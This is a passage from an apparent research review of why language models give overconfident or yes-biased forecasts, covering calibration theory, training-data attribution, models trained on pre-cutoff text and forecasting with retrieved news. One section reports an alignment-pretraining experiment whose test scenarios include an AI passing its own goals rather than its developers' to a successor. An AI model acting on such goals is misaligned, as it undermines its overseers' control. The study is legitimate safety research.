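A model could also learn to rely more on some sources than others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with made-up names for famous people. Some training documents defined a name, such as by stating that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and included one of two random strings to represent the definition's source. Other documents contained questions and answers about the made-up names. The answers were always consistent with one source's definitions (xyz was a queen) and never with the other's.

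The researchers then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, without any questions. The model later answered questions about names better when the reliable source had defined them. Because all the new definitions were correct, only the earlier training could explain the difference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets this as a model inferring a source's reliability from evidence scattered across its training data.

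The effect was small and was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It grew with model size and with how consistently each source was right or wrong. But on one test, the model learned definitions from a completely new source better than those from the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

This kind of learning depends on the questions and answers, from which the model can learn which source was right. Unscored predictions lack this feedback, so if no later text settles whether a columnist was right, the model learns nothing directly about that columnist's accuracy. It might still generalize from similar writers whose predictions did resolve, or from articles about how badly pundits forecast.

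To forecast well, a model also has to judge how far to trust a prediction, for example by lowering a stated 90% to 70%. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) suggests that training can teach this. Small networks had to make numerical predictions from descriptions that were reliable 100%, 99% or 90% of the time, depending on the network. Each network learned to weight the descriptions about as heavily as their reliability in training justified. When the reliability changed in testing, the networks kept using the old weight, since nothing in a description showed how far to trust it. A language model could make a similar mistake by discounting foreign policy experts' predictions as much as it learned to discount sportswriters'.

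Models may also fail to discount a source that they have reason to distrust. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with another predictor's answer and that predictor's accuracy. Both models moved substantially toward the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 0% or 25%, which is no better than chance. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but not using that judgment. A model that had read extensively about Tetlock's work could still have the second problem.

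The last remedy is to prompt the model to imitate a better author. In the 2025 study *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, researchers put each document's web address in front of it during most of pretraining, and could later steer the model by putting a suitable address in front of a prompt. Ordinary pretraining has no such labels, but writing style may substitute for them. Zong and colleagues could often tell good forecasters from bad ones by their wording, so a language model could presumably learn the difference too.

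Telling a model that it is an expert forecaster doesn't guarantee good forecasts. dynomight told GPT-4 that it was an expert superforecaster who knew Tetlock's work, then gave it 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold. GPT-4 was still overconfident. Events it rated at 20% happened about 35% to 40% of the time, and events it rated at 80% happened about 60% to 75% of the time. dynomight didn't try another prompt for comparison, so the instruction may still have helped.

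### What theory says about calibration after pretraining

Training with a proper score doesn't always produce calibrated probabilities. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give an example in which logistic regression, a simple statistical method, minimizes the log score but is still badly calibrated. They prove that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its final probabilities would improve the score much. If events a model rates at 80% happen 60% of the time, replacing every 80% with 60% would improve its score. A large network trained on plenty of data should already have learned such an easy correction.

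Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply similar reasoning to text. Suppose a model gives a group of continuations a total probability of m, while they make up a share t of the training text. Multiply their probabilities by s and rescale all probabilities so that they add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the average penalty becomes

−t ln s + ln(1 − m + ms).

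At s = 1, the slope of the penalty is m − t, so if m differs from t, a small change in s lowers the penalty. Training should therefore bring m close to t.

In the football previews, a model that gives "win" 70% has m = 0.7 and t = 0.9. The slope is −0.2, so raising the probability lowers the penalty until the probability reaches 90%. The same reasoning explains why a model becomes calibrated to text and why learning from previews makes it miscalibrated about events.

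Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define calibration over pieces of information rather than tokens. They consider token calibration a weak standard, because old models that looked only at the previous two words met it while producing mostly gibberish. Under their definition, a model is calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear in natural text with that same probability, on average. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes calibration as agreement between a model's probabilities and the share of its statements that are factual. These definitions agree if the text is true, which Kalai and Vempala assume. They can differ in a collection of predictions, where "the favourite will win" might appear in 90% of previews but be false for 30% of matches.

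*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends the theory to the meanings of answers, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Its central prediction is that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Tests on trivia and maths questions supported this. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, report that base models are typically well calibrated on multiple-choice exams too.

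Several assumptions behind these results fail for future events:

- **True training text.** Kalai and Vempala, and later Kalai and colleagues, assume that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real models copy errors from their training text, but don't analyse this formally. Many predictions turn out to be errors.
- **An unchanging world.** Kalai and Vempala assume that the world stays the same. Next year's elections will have different candidates and conditions from those in the training text.
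- **Familiar questions.** The theory of calibration over meanings requires test questions to resemble a sizeable part of the training text. Trivia questions do, and the most common answer on the web is usually right. For next year's election, the training text contains no result, only predictions and the results of earlier elections.
- **An answer the model can anticipate.** A model that reasons step by step often can't tell in advance what it will conclude. When base models reasoned through maths problems, they became underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but many individual attempts gave something else. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibrated forecasts from a model that reasons at length, and no reason to expect overconfident ones.

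Post-training that rewards preferred answers also removes the guarantee, though a reward based on a proper score for real outcomes could restore it.

### What each argument predicts

The arguments lead to different expectations about what researchers should observe.

| Comparison | If models mostly repeat predictions | If models mostly learn from results and reliable sources |
|---|---|---|
| One question asked neutrally, as a newspaper column and as a tournament forecast | The neutral version gets an answer close to the column's | The neutral version gets an answer close to the tournament's |
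| Topics where most writers lean one way | The model's errors lean the same way | The model's errors don't follow the writers |
| Topics with many predictions and quick results, such as sport | Overconfident | Well calibrated |
| Larger models in the same family | Closer to the rates at which writers make each prediction | Closer to the rates at which events happen |
| Base models, before post-training | Already overconfident | Roughly calibrated |
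| Training text with predictions removed and results kept | Forecasts change a lot | Forecasts change little |

dynomight's results offer an early test of the row about sport. GPT-4 was well calibrated on sports questions and very badly calibrated on personal ones, such as whether the person asking would have taken a pledge to give to charity by 1 July. This fits learning from results better than repeating pundits, since columnists write constantly about sport and never about a stranger's pledge. But the evidence is weak. Splitting 5,000 forecasts among 16 topics left few in each group, and GPT-4 had already gone through post-training. It may also have been calibrated on sport because it hardly committed itself: the four sports forecasts that dynomight prints are all 50% or 60%.

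## Tracing stated confidence back to training documents

Theory does not settle whether a model's forecasts follow columnists' predictions or reports of results. One way to find out is to search the training text for the documents that shaped an answer. Researchers have mainly done this for confidence in factual answers, such as trivia, rather than in forecasts.

### Where people write "I'm sure"

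Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, inserted 50 expressions of certainty, doubt or sourcing between a trivia question and the model's answer. For example, the model might have to complete "What is the capital of France? I'm certain it's". OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after expressions of doubt and 40% of the time after expressions of certainty. Much of the gap came from verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows. On questions about capital cities, "We realize it's" cut accuracy to 14%, while many other expressions left it at 100%. The gap was smaller in GPT-4, which scored 82% after hedges and 79% after phrases such as "I'm certain" on one question set.

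To look for an explanation, the researchers searched the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text that includes the question-and-answer forums of Stack Exchange. "I'm sure" and "it must be" were more common in questions (280 times per million words) than in answers (104), while "it could be" and "maybe it's" were more common in answers (436) than in questions (222). People asking for help write "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people answering write "I think this should work". A model that had learned this pattern could treat "I'm sure" as a sign that the writer doesn't know the answer.

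This is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it by changing the training text. OpenAI has not published GPT-3's training data, so the Pile is only a stand-in for it. And the experiment measured how a model reacts to confident wording in a prompt, not how confident its own answers are.

Numbers match stated confidence more closely. Zhou and colleagues read 100 forum passages containing "100%" and found that 44 negated it, half of them to express doubt ("I'm not 100% sure"). Only three claimed complete certainty. Percentages in the Pile cluster at round values, with spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%. Models' stated confidence clusters too. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé report that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on one dataset, and that over half of its stated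 confidences were exactly 95%. The model may have copied a common number, but "95%" on the web often belongs to the phrase "95% confidence interval", so its frequency is poor evidence of how sure people are.

Comparing languages gives better evidence that models learn their wording from text. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked GPT-4o the same exam questions in five languages. It hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers but expressed strong certainty in 80% of its Mandarin ones, which matches how linguists describe speakers of the two languages. Its accuracy was about 77% in Japanese and 76% in Mandarin, so a difference in knowledge can't explain this. However, each prompt included ten sample answers using expressions that crowdworkers had supplied in that language, so part of the difference may come from the prompt.

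### TracVC

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to link stated confidence to particular documents. Their method, TracVC, has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question, then ask for the probability that its answer is correct.
2. Search the training data for ten documents that best match the words of the question and answer ("content documents"), and ten that best match the words of the confidence request and the model's reply ("confidence documents").
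3. Compute a loss gradient for each document. The loss is the training penalty, and its gradient describes how the penalty would change if each of the model's internal numbers changed slightly. Do the same for the whole exchange, including the stated confidence.
4. Measure how closely each document's gradient points in the same direction as the exchange's, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive score suggests that a small training step on the document would also make the exchange more likely.

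For a question about who escaped from Alcatraz, a content document might be an article about the prison, and a confidence document might be a page explaining how to report a probability. Each question gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of one content document and one confidence document. The researchers add up the results over all questions:

ratio = (pairs in which the content document scores higher) / (pairs in which the confidence document scores higher).

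A ratio above 1 means the content documents win more often than the confidence documents. Ignoring ties, a ratio of r means the content documents win r / (1 + r) of the pairs.

The study covered 11 open models from the OLMo and Llama families, counting versions from different stages of post-training. The 4,817 questions came from five sets: Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA, PopQA and TruthfulQA. These are the ratios for the three finished OLMo models, whose names include their size in billions of parameters:

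| Model | Pretraining documents | Post-training documents | Combined | Pairs won by content documents (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

OLMo2-13B's combined ratio was below 1 on every question set, ranging from 0.74 to 0.84. Xia and colleagues conclude that the model may imitate the language of certainty without learning when certainty is justified. They also note that the largest model had the lowest ratio, and suggest that larger models may pick up more superficial patterns. The comparison included only one 13-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence about size in general.

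Later stages of post-training, which used preferences between answers or rewards for correct ones, moved the ratio in different directions, raising it for OLMo-7B and the Llama model but not for the two OLMo 2 models. The ratio generally didn't cross 1 during these stages, which the researchers take as a hint that pretraining determines whether it is above or below 1. But every version they tested had already been trained on example answers, so that first stage of post-training could equally have determined it.

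### What the ratio can explain

The ratio barely depends on the confidence the model stated. When Xia and colleagues removed that number from the exchange and recomputed the gradients, the combined ratios were 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17, almost the same as before. They present this as a sign that the method is robust. But it also means that the ratio can't explain why a model wrote 95% instead of 60%, which an explanation of overconfidence must do.

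The ratio also seems to depend more on the model than on the training text. The researchers searched the same pretraining collection with the same questions for both OLMo 2 models, so the retrieved documents should differ only as much as the models' answers and stated numbers did. Yet the pretraining ratio was 0.75 for one model and 1.12 for the other.

Other ways of summarizing the same scores lead to different conclusions. With OLMo-7B, a confidence document from pretraining was the most influential document for more than half of the questions, even though that model's ratio is above 1. With OLMo2-13B, the content documents had the higher average score but scored lower in most of the pairs.

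Searching by shared words can also miss confident texts. A search for words such as "probability" and "correct" would probably not find a column containing the sentence "the government will fall". The confidence documents are therefore texts that mention confidence and may not be overconfident, while the content documents could include the overconfident texts. If TracVC were applied to a question about the government's survival, a high ratio might mean that the model had relied on columnists.

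The scoring step may also favour shared words, because TracVC takes its gradients at the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the model. According to *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), gradient similarity at the embeddings depends on the words two texts share, although context matters too. The word "not" scored 0.34 between two sentences that used it similarly, but −0.05 when one sentence used it in "not only … but".

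There is also evidence that stated confidence involves more than imitation. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) intervened on models' internal activity and found that a model evaluates its answer as it writes it, stores the result just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked for a confidence number. Web text could still have taught the model what number to attach to a doubtful answer.

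### Confidence markers in example answers

The example answers used in post-training are much easier to search than pretraining text. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted markers of certainty and doubt in 10,000 examples from each of four post-training datasets. Certainty markers outnumbered doubt markers in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. In every dataset except Aya, most markers were neutral or ambiguous.

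These counts are a rough guide to overconfidence. The list of certainty markers includes "will", "must" and "should", so "the window will close when you press the button" counts as certain. It also includes "likely" and "probable", which forecasters use to express uncertainty. Correct answers ought to sound certain, so the counts would have to be compared with the dataset's accuracy.

This exception matters because both OLMo 2 models in the TracVC study learned from a version of Tülu 3. An excess of certainty markers in the example answers they were trained on is therefore unlikely to explain any overconfidence they have. Preference data that penalizes doubt could still contribute.

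Ulmer and colleagues also found that the markers most common in news, books, Reddit comments and scientific papers tend to be the most common in commercial models' answers, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. But they didn't know whether the models had trained on those texts, and words such as "may" and "will" are common in almost any English.

### Influence scores and retraining

A document influenced a model if the model would have been different without it. Testing this directly would take far too much computation because the model would have to be retrained once for every document, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients. Several studies have checked these estimates, and the results have been mostly discouraging.

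In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones, fine-tuned models on them and tried to trace harmful answers back to the harmful examples. With equal numbers of each, plain gradient matching identified a harmful example 95% of the time for Llama 2. With 230 harmless examples, it did so only 0.1% of the time, while a method that compared the model's internal representations of the texts still succeeded 98% of the time. Pundits' predictions are presumably a small part of pretraining text too, so gradient-based methods may also fail to trace them.

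TracVC adapts an older method called TracIn, which assumes a simpler training procedure than developers now use. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates based on the same assumption with the true effects of leaving one example out of one training step. The rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.48 in two language models. Correcting the assumption raised them to between 0.28 and 0.84.

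In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that supported a particular fact or grammatical rule, then checked whether those sentences received high influence scores. On average, high-scoring sentences were relevant, but gradient similarity was the weakest of the three methods tested. For facts, no method had more than 35% of its top ten sentences mention both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. Scaling all gradients to the same length, as TracVC also does, gave too much weight to very short texts such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." If confidence documents tend to be shorter than content documents, this alone could lower TracVC's ratio.

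The study closest to stated confidence concerns abstention, where a model declines to answer an unanswerable question. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues used influence scores to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four models, including OLMo2-7B. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention. Rewriting their answers as refusals made the models abstain more, and had a larger effect than rewriting random examples. Influence scores can therefore identify examples worth rewriting even when they don't predict the effect of deleting them.

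### A version for forecasts

A study of forecasts would need a model with public training data and questions whose outcomes became known only after that data was collected. Otherwise the search might find documents that report the outcome. The researchers would compare unscored predictions, reports of past results and scored forecasts on the same subject, instead of content and confidence documents. They would have to search by meaning as well as by words, and match the groups for length.

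The score should also concern the number itself. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that the prime minister will lose a confidence vote, while such forecasts come true only 70% of the time. For each document d, the researchers could calculate

contrast(d) = influence of d on the answer "90%" − influence of d on the answer "70%".

A positive contrast would mean that the document pushes the model toward the more extreme forecast. Sindlinger and colleagues made a similar comparison, between a right and a wrong sentence, and found it essential for two of their four grammatical rules. The suspicion about unscored predictions would be supported if columns pushed the model toward 90% while reports of past votes pushed it toward 70%, as long as this pattern held over hundreds of questions and was stronger on subjects where the model is more overconfident.

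Confirming the result would still require retraining the model, once with the suspect predictions removed and once with them rewritten to express suitable uncertainty. This step takes the most computation. Xia and colleagues used about 642 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for all of TracVC, which involved no retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check influence scores by retraining.

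## Experiments that change the text a model learns from or reads

The most direct way to test the effect of unscored predictions would be to pretrain two models on the same text, with the predictions removed from one copy, and score both models' forecasts. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest experiments change how pretraining text describes AI systems, cut off the text at a certain date, or give a trained model news articles to read before it forecasts.

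### A controlled change to pretraining text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The baseline model learned from this text unchanged. For the second model, the researchers removed documents about AI, roughly 9% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to replace them. The last two models learned from the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems choosing a harmful ("misaligned") action in a high-stakes situation, and the other's described AI systems choosing the "aligned" action.

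The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can pass on its developers' goals or its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each type per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The models chose the misaligned option this often before post-training:

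| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI documents filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had a large effect on both sets of questions, but the misaligned ones had a small effect, and only on the questions they covered. Ordinary web text may already contain so many descriptions of misbehaving AIs that another 1% adds little. The small effect could also be partly chance, because the researchers trained each model only once and their error bars account only for changes in prompt wording.

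All four models then received the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preferences between answers. When the models were also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on aligned documents chose misaligned options 9% of the time, against 34% for the baseline. The model trained on misaligned documents also did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. But misaligned documents had a lasting harmful effect when the researchers added them only late in training.

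### How far the result carries over to forecasts

The experiment shows that 1% of the training text can change a model's choices, and that the change can survive post-training. Unscored predictions may make up more than 1% of training text, so they could plausibly affect a model's forecasts. But the experiment differs from the case of unscored predictions in several ways.

The synthetic documents described AI assistants, the role the model was given in the test. Newspaper columns don't describe how AI assistants forecast, so they could have a similar effect only if the model picked up the columnists' habits, which is a different kind of learning. Documents in which AI assistants make rash predictions would be closer to the synthetic ones.

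The synthetic documents also closely matched the test questions. A major election may attract thousands of published predictions, but many forecasting questions concern events that hardly anyone has written about. Those questions resemble the test questions without matching documents, where the misaligned documents had no effect.

Finally, the correct rate of misaligned choices is zero, so any increase is bad. But a forecast that rises from 60% to 66% may have become better or worse, depending on how often such events happen. An experiment on predictions would therefore have to score the forecasts against outcomes.

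The results of filtering out predictions would also be harder to interpret. A column predicting that the government will fall may also report the latest polls and the state of the coalition. If deleting such columns made forecasts worse, the loss of those facts could be the cause. Tice and colleagues got better results from adding good examples than from filtering out bad ones. Adding well-calibrated forecasts may likewise work better than deleting columns, but this is only an analogy.

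Researchers could run this kind of experiment with relatively little computing time by taking an existing open model, training it a little longer on columns or on scored forecasts, and comparing the results. Each of Tice and colleagues' four models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor for training AI. They also tried adding aligned documents only in a final extra billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After post-training, that model chose misaligned options 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had the documents throughout. At the same processing speed, training on a billion tokens would take roughly 40 H100 hours.

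### Models trained only on text before a date

Some researchers train models only on text written before a certain date, then ask them about later events whose outcomes are already known. This gives the researchers thousands of questions they can score immediately. If the documents are dated correctly, none of the answers appear in the training text.

Historians and AI researchers have built several of these models from old books and newspapers. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, trained mostly on books from Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model trained on books, newspapers, patents and court cases. Economic historians in Zurich built Ranke-4B, which Kocur lists in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) as a predecessor of his models of nineteenth-century Polish. Finance researchers prefer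 recent cutoffs. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year. *DatedGPT* (2026) and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) also present a separate model for each year.

| Model | Parameters | Text collected (tokens) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
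| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | Several, 1913 to 1946 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | End of 1930 |
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | 70 billion | Yearly, 1999 to 2024 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion per version | Yearly, 2013 to 2024 |
| Kelly and colleagues' largest | 4 billion | 1 trillion | Yearly, 2013 to 2024 |

These models differ from ordinary ones in the date of their training text, but not in how much of it consists of predictions, since newspapers in 1913 also published pundits. Comparing models with different cutoff dates therefore can't isolate the effect of unscored predictions. Levine and colleagues came closer to comparing kinds of text. They trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation, and compared the two models on language, arithmetic and knowledge. A similar pair, trained on old newspapers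 with and without the opinion pages, could test the effect of predictions.

### What surprise at later events measures

The makers of TypewriterLM and Talkie tested how surprising their models found descriptions of later events. The measure is

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / (length of the description in bytes),

where one byte is roughly one letter. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. TypewriterLM's surprise began to rise around its cutoff, while that of Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained on modern text, stayed flat. Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

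This is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly work, but a model's surprise at a description of an event doesn't measure the probability it would forecast for that event. At one bit per byte, a 60-letter description has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion. Even a description of an event that everyone expected would get a tiny probability, because there are many other ways to describe the event and many other things to write about.

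New words also raise surprise. Kocur put period words and later words into matching sentences and found that his largest model's surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for the later words. For a ten-letter word, that is 31 bits, which makes the word about two billion times less probable. A model trained on text up to 1930 could therefore assign a low probability to a description of a moon landing because of the newer words in it, even if the model assigned a high probability to space travel.

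A fairer test would compare two outcomes in nearly the same words. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 2^-40 to "Labour wins the 1945 election" and 2^-39 to "The Conservatives win the 1945 election." The second is twice as probable, so if these are the only two outcomes, the model gives Labour a 33% chance. Researchers could score hundreds of such forecasts, although one sentence may also be more probable simply because its party's name is more common in text.

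The teams behind the historical models have announced plans for forecasting tests but have not published scores. Luo and colleagues list retrospective forecasting as a future direction, and Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, name forecasting elections as one aim of work like theirs on Ranke-4B. *Chronologic* (2026) reports Brier scores for Talkie, but these measure how faithfully a model represents the past. The other evidence is anecdotal. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports an answer from Talkie that expressed doubt that there would be a second world war. That may reflect the hopes of writers in 1930, but calibration can't be judged from one answer without a probability.

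### Forecasts scored on models with a cutoff

The models with recent cutoffs have been tested on tasks closer to forecasting. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) asked versions of ChronoGPT to complete a list of American presidents and sentences about major events. No version named a president or event from after its cutoff. The researchers were checking for leakage, so they recorded only the most probable answer. They would have recorded the same answer from a model that gave Barack Obama a 30% chance in 2007 as from one that gave him none. The answers also suggest limited political knowledge, because the versions from 2005 to 2007 named George W. Bush as the winner in 2008, although he had won twice and could not run again.

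*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gave models only the date of a quarter and asked whether American economic growth had been above or below 2%, for 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. When each question went to a ChronoGPT version with a cutoff before that quarter, the AUC was 0.48, about the same as guessing. But the version with a 2011 cutoff reached 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onward, even though their results came after its cutoff. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to prior associations with dates and eras, which can happen to match the periods when growth was high. A score slightly above chance is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast.

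They also tested whether a statistical model estimated growth and inflation better when its inputs included the language models' readings of the US central bank's statements and minutes. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant improvement. With only 50 quarters of data, though, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

Other studies of these models evaluate them by investment returns. For example, He and colleagues had ChronoGPT label headlines as favourable or unfavourable and traded on the labels. A profitable portfolio shows that the labels contain information about returns, but not whether events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. The AUC doesn't measure calibration either, so none of these results shows whether a model with a cutoff is overconfident.

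Web text presumably contains more predictions about the next few months than about events several years away. If those predictions strongly affected a model's forecasts, the forecasts might change with distance from the cutoff. *FOReCAst* (2025) tested ordinary models and found no consistent change in performance. This doesn't rule out an effect, because helpful facts and harmful predictions could cancel each other out.

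### News read at forecast time

Changing what a finished model reads is much easier than changing its training text, because researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without news. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) did this with 500 yes-or-no questions from forecasting sites, of which 15% resolved Yes. The researchers searched 17.4 million articles and used only those a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. The model rated the articles for relevance, summarized the most relevant ones and made five forecasts, and the researchers took the median.

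| Model and input | Mean forecast | ECE | Brier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no news | 33% | 0.183 | 0.159 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 49% | 0.343 | 0.250 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less news and a cautious prompt | 39% | 0.242 | 0.184 | 0.744 |
| Hermes-3-8B, no news | 42% | 0.270 | 0.192 | 0.719 |
| Hermes-3-8B, news | 48% | 0.325 | 0.226 | 0.750 |

News made both models slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but it raised forecasts that were already too high. The gap between Qwen's mean forecast and the share of events that happened grew from 0.18 to 0.34. The square of this gap, which is one part of the Brier score, rose from 0.03 to 0.12 and accounts for about nine-tenths of the score's increase. Answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127, better than any of these forecasters. Together, a prompt that stressed base rates and distrust of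 speculation and a stricter limit on articles reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

This is a yes-bias, though Lu and Zhang call it an optimism bias. They didn't sort the questions by whether the outcome was welcome, and a question can be about a bankruptcy as easily as a peace deal. Nearly all the errors also went in one direction. With news, Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.343, and the gap between its mean forecast and the share of Yes outcomes was 0.34. The ECE would have been larger than the gap if some groups of forecasts had been too high and others too low. Ordinary overconfidence would have made the low forecasts too low, and hedging would have made any forecasts above 50% too low.

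The likely cause is that journalists write about things that might happen. A search for news about a government's fall finds articles about rebels and crisis meetings, but nobody writes an article after a quiet week to say that the government survived. A model that treats every relevant article as evidence for Yes will give probabilities that are too high, even if every article is accurate.

Some of those articles also contain unscored predictions. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) describes a model that was asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025. Without news, the model answered No, with a confidence of 0.34. After reading about record highs and strategists who had raised their targets to 6,100, it answered Yes, with 0.54, and was wrong. On another question, headlines saying that tariffs on China were "likely" to reach 150% changed a correct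 No into a wrong Yes. Karkar and Chopra picked these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. Lu and Zhang found that fabricated news can also move forecasts.

Karkar and Chopra tested four models, including GPT-5, on 150 questions, with and without ten news snippets per question. The average accuracy of the four models was:

| Topic (25 questions each) | Without news | With news |
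|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sport | 52% | 59% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 64% to 62%. With only 25 questions per topic, even the larger differences could be partly luck. The study's Brier scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. At that accuracy, the score could not exceed 0.34 if the model's confidence referred to its own answer and never fell below 50%. The scoring probably treated the model's confidence in some No answers as the probability of Yes.

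In other tests, news usually improves forecasts. *Hindcast* (2026) gave models access to an archive that stopped at the forecast date, and this improved the Brier score for eight of nine open models. Lu and Zhang tested only two small, older models, so the harm they found may not apply to stronger ones. But a better Brier score doesn't rule out a yes-bias, because useful facts in the news could outweigh the harm from the bias.

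None of these studies separates the predictions in news articles from the facts. To separate them, researchers could delete only the predictions from the retrieved articles and repeat the forecasts. If Qwen's mean forecast stayed near 49%, the yes-bias would come from which events journalists cover rather than from pundits' predictions.

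## Comparing models before and after post-training

Overconfidence and yes-bias could also come from post-training. Developers of many open models publish both the base and chat versions, so researchers can give both the same questions to test this without training a model. Suppose the base version assigns a 75% chance to events that happen 75% of the time, while the chat version assigns them 90%. Both versions learned from the same newspaper columns, so the chat version's overconfidence can't be a simple copy of what columnists write. If the base version also assigned them 90%, the overconfidence would predate post-training.

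In theory, pretraining should leave a base model roughly calibrated on familiar questions. Most studies of factual questions find this when they measure confidence using token probabilities. There is much less evidence about uncertain events.

### What can distort the comparison

A base model continues text, while a chat model takes input in a chat template, which marks each message as the user's or the assistant's. The two versions therefore usually get different prompts, and even small differences can matter. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can give very different sets of answers to two phrasings of the same question.

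The form of the answers also differs, which affects measured confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence by the average probability of an answer's tokens, and counted wrong answers with an average of at least 95% as confident errors. The base version of Mistral-7B answered in about three tokens and made 186 confident errors. A version tuned on example answers made only 13, because it wrote full sentences, which offer many choices of wording and so lower the average token probability. The tuned version had not become more cautious, and with a threshold of 80% it made slightly more confident errors than the base version (1,473 against 1,341).

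Base models also tend not to follow formatting instructions. In Cho and Koshiyama's *OptimismBench* (2026), the chat version of Mistral-Small-24B always gave a readable probability, but the base version did so in only 11% of its replies. Researchers have to discard the rest, and the replies that remain may not be typical.

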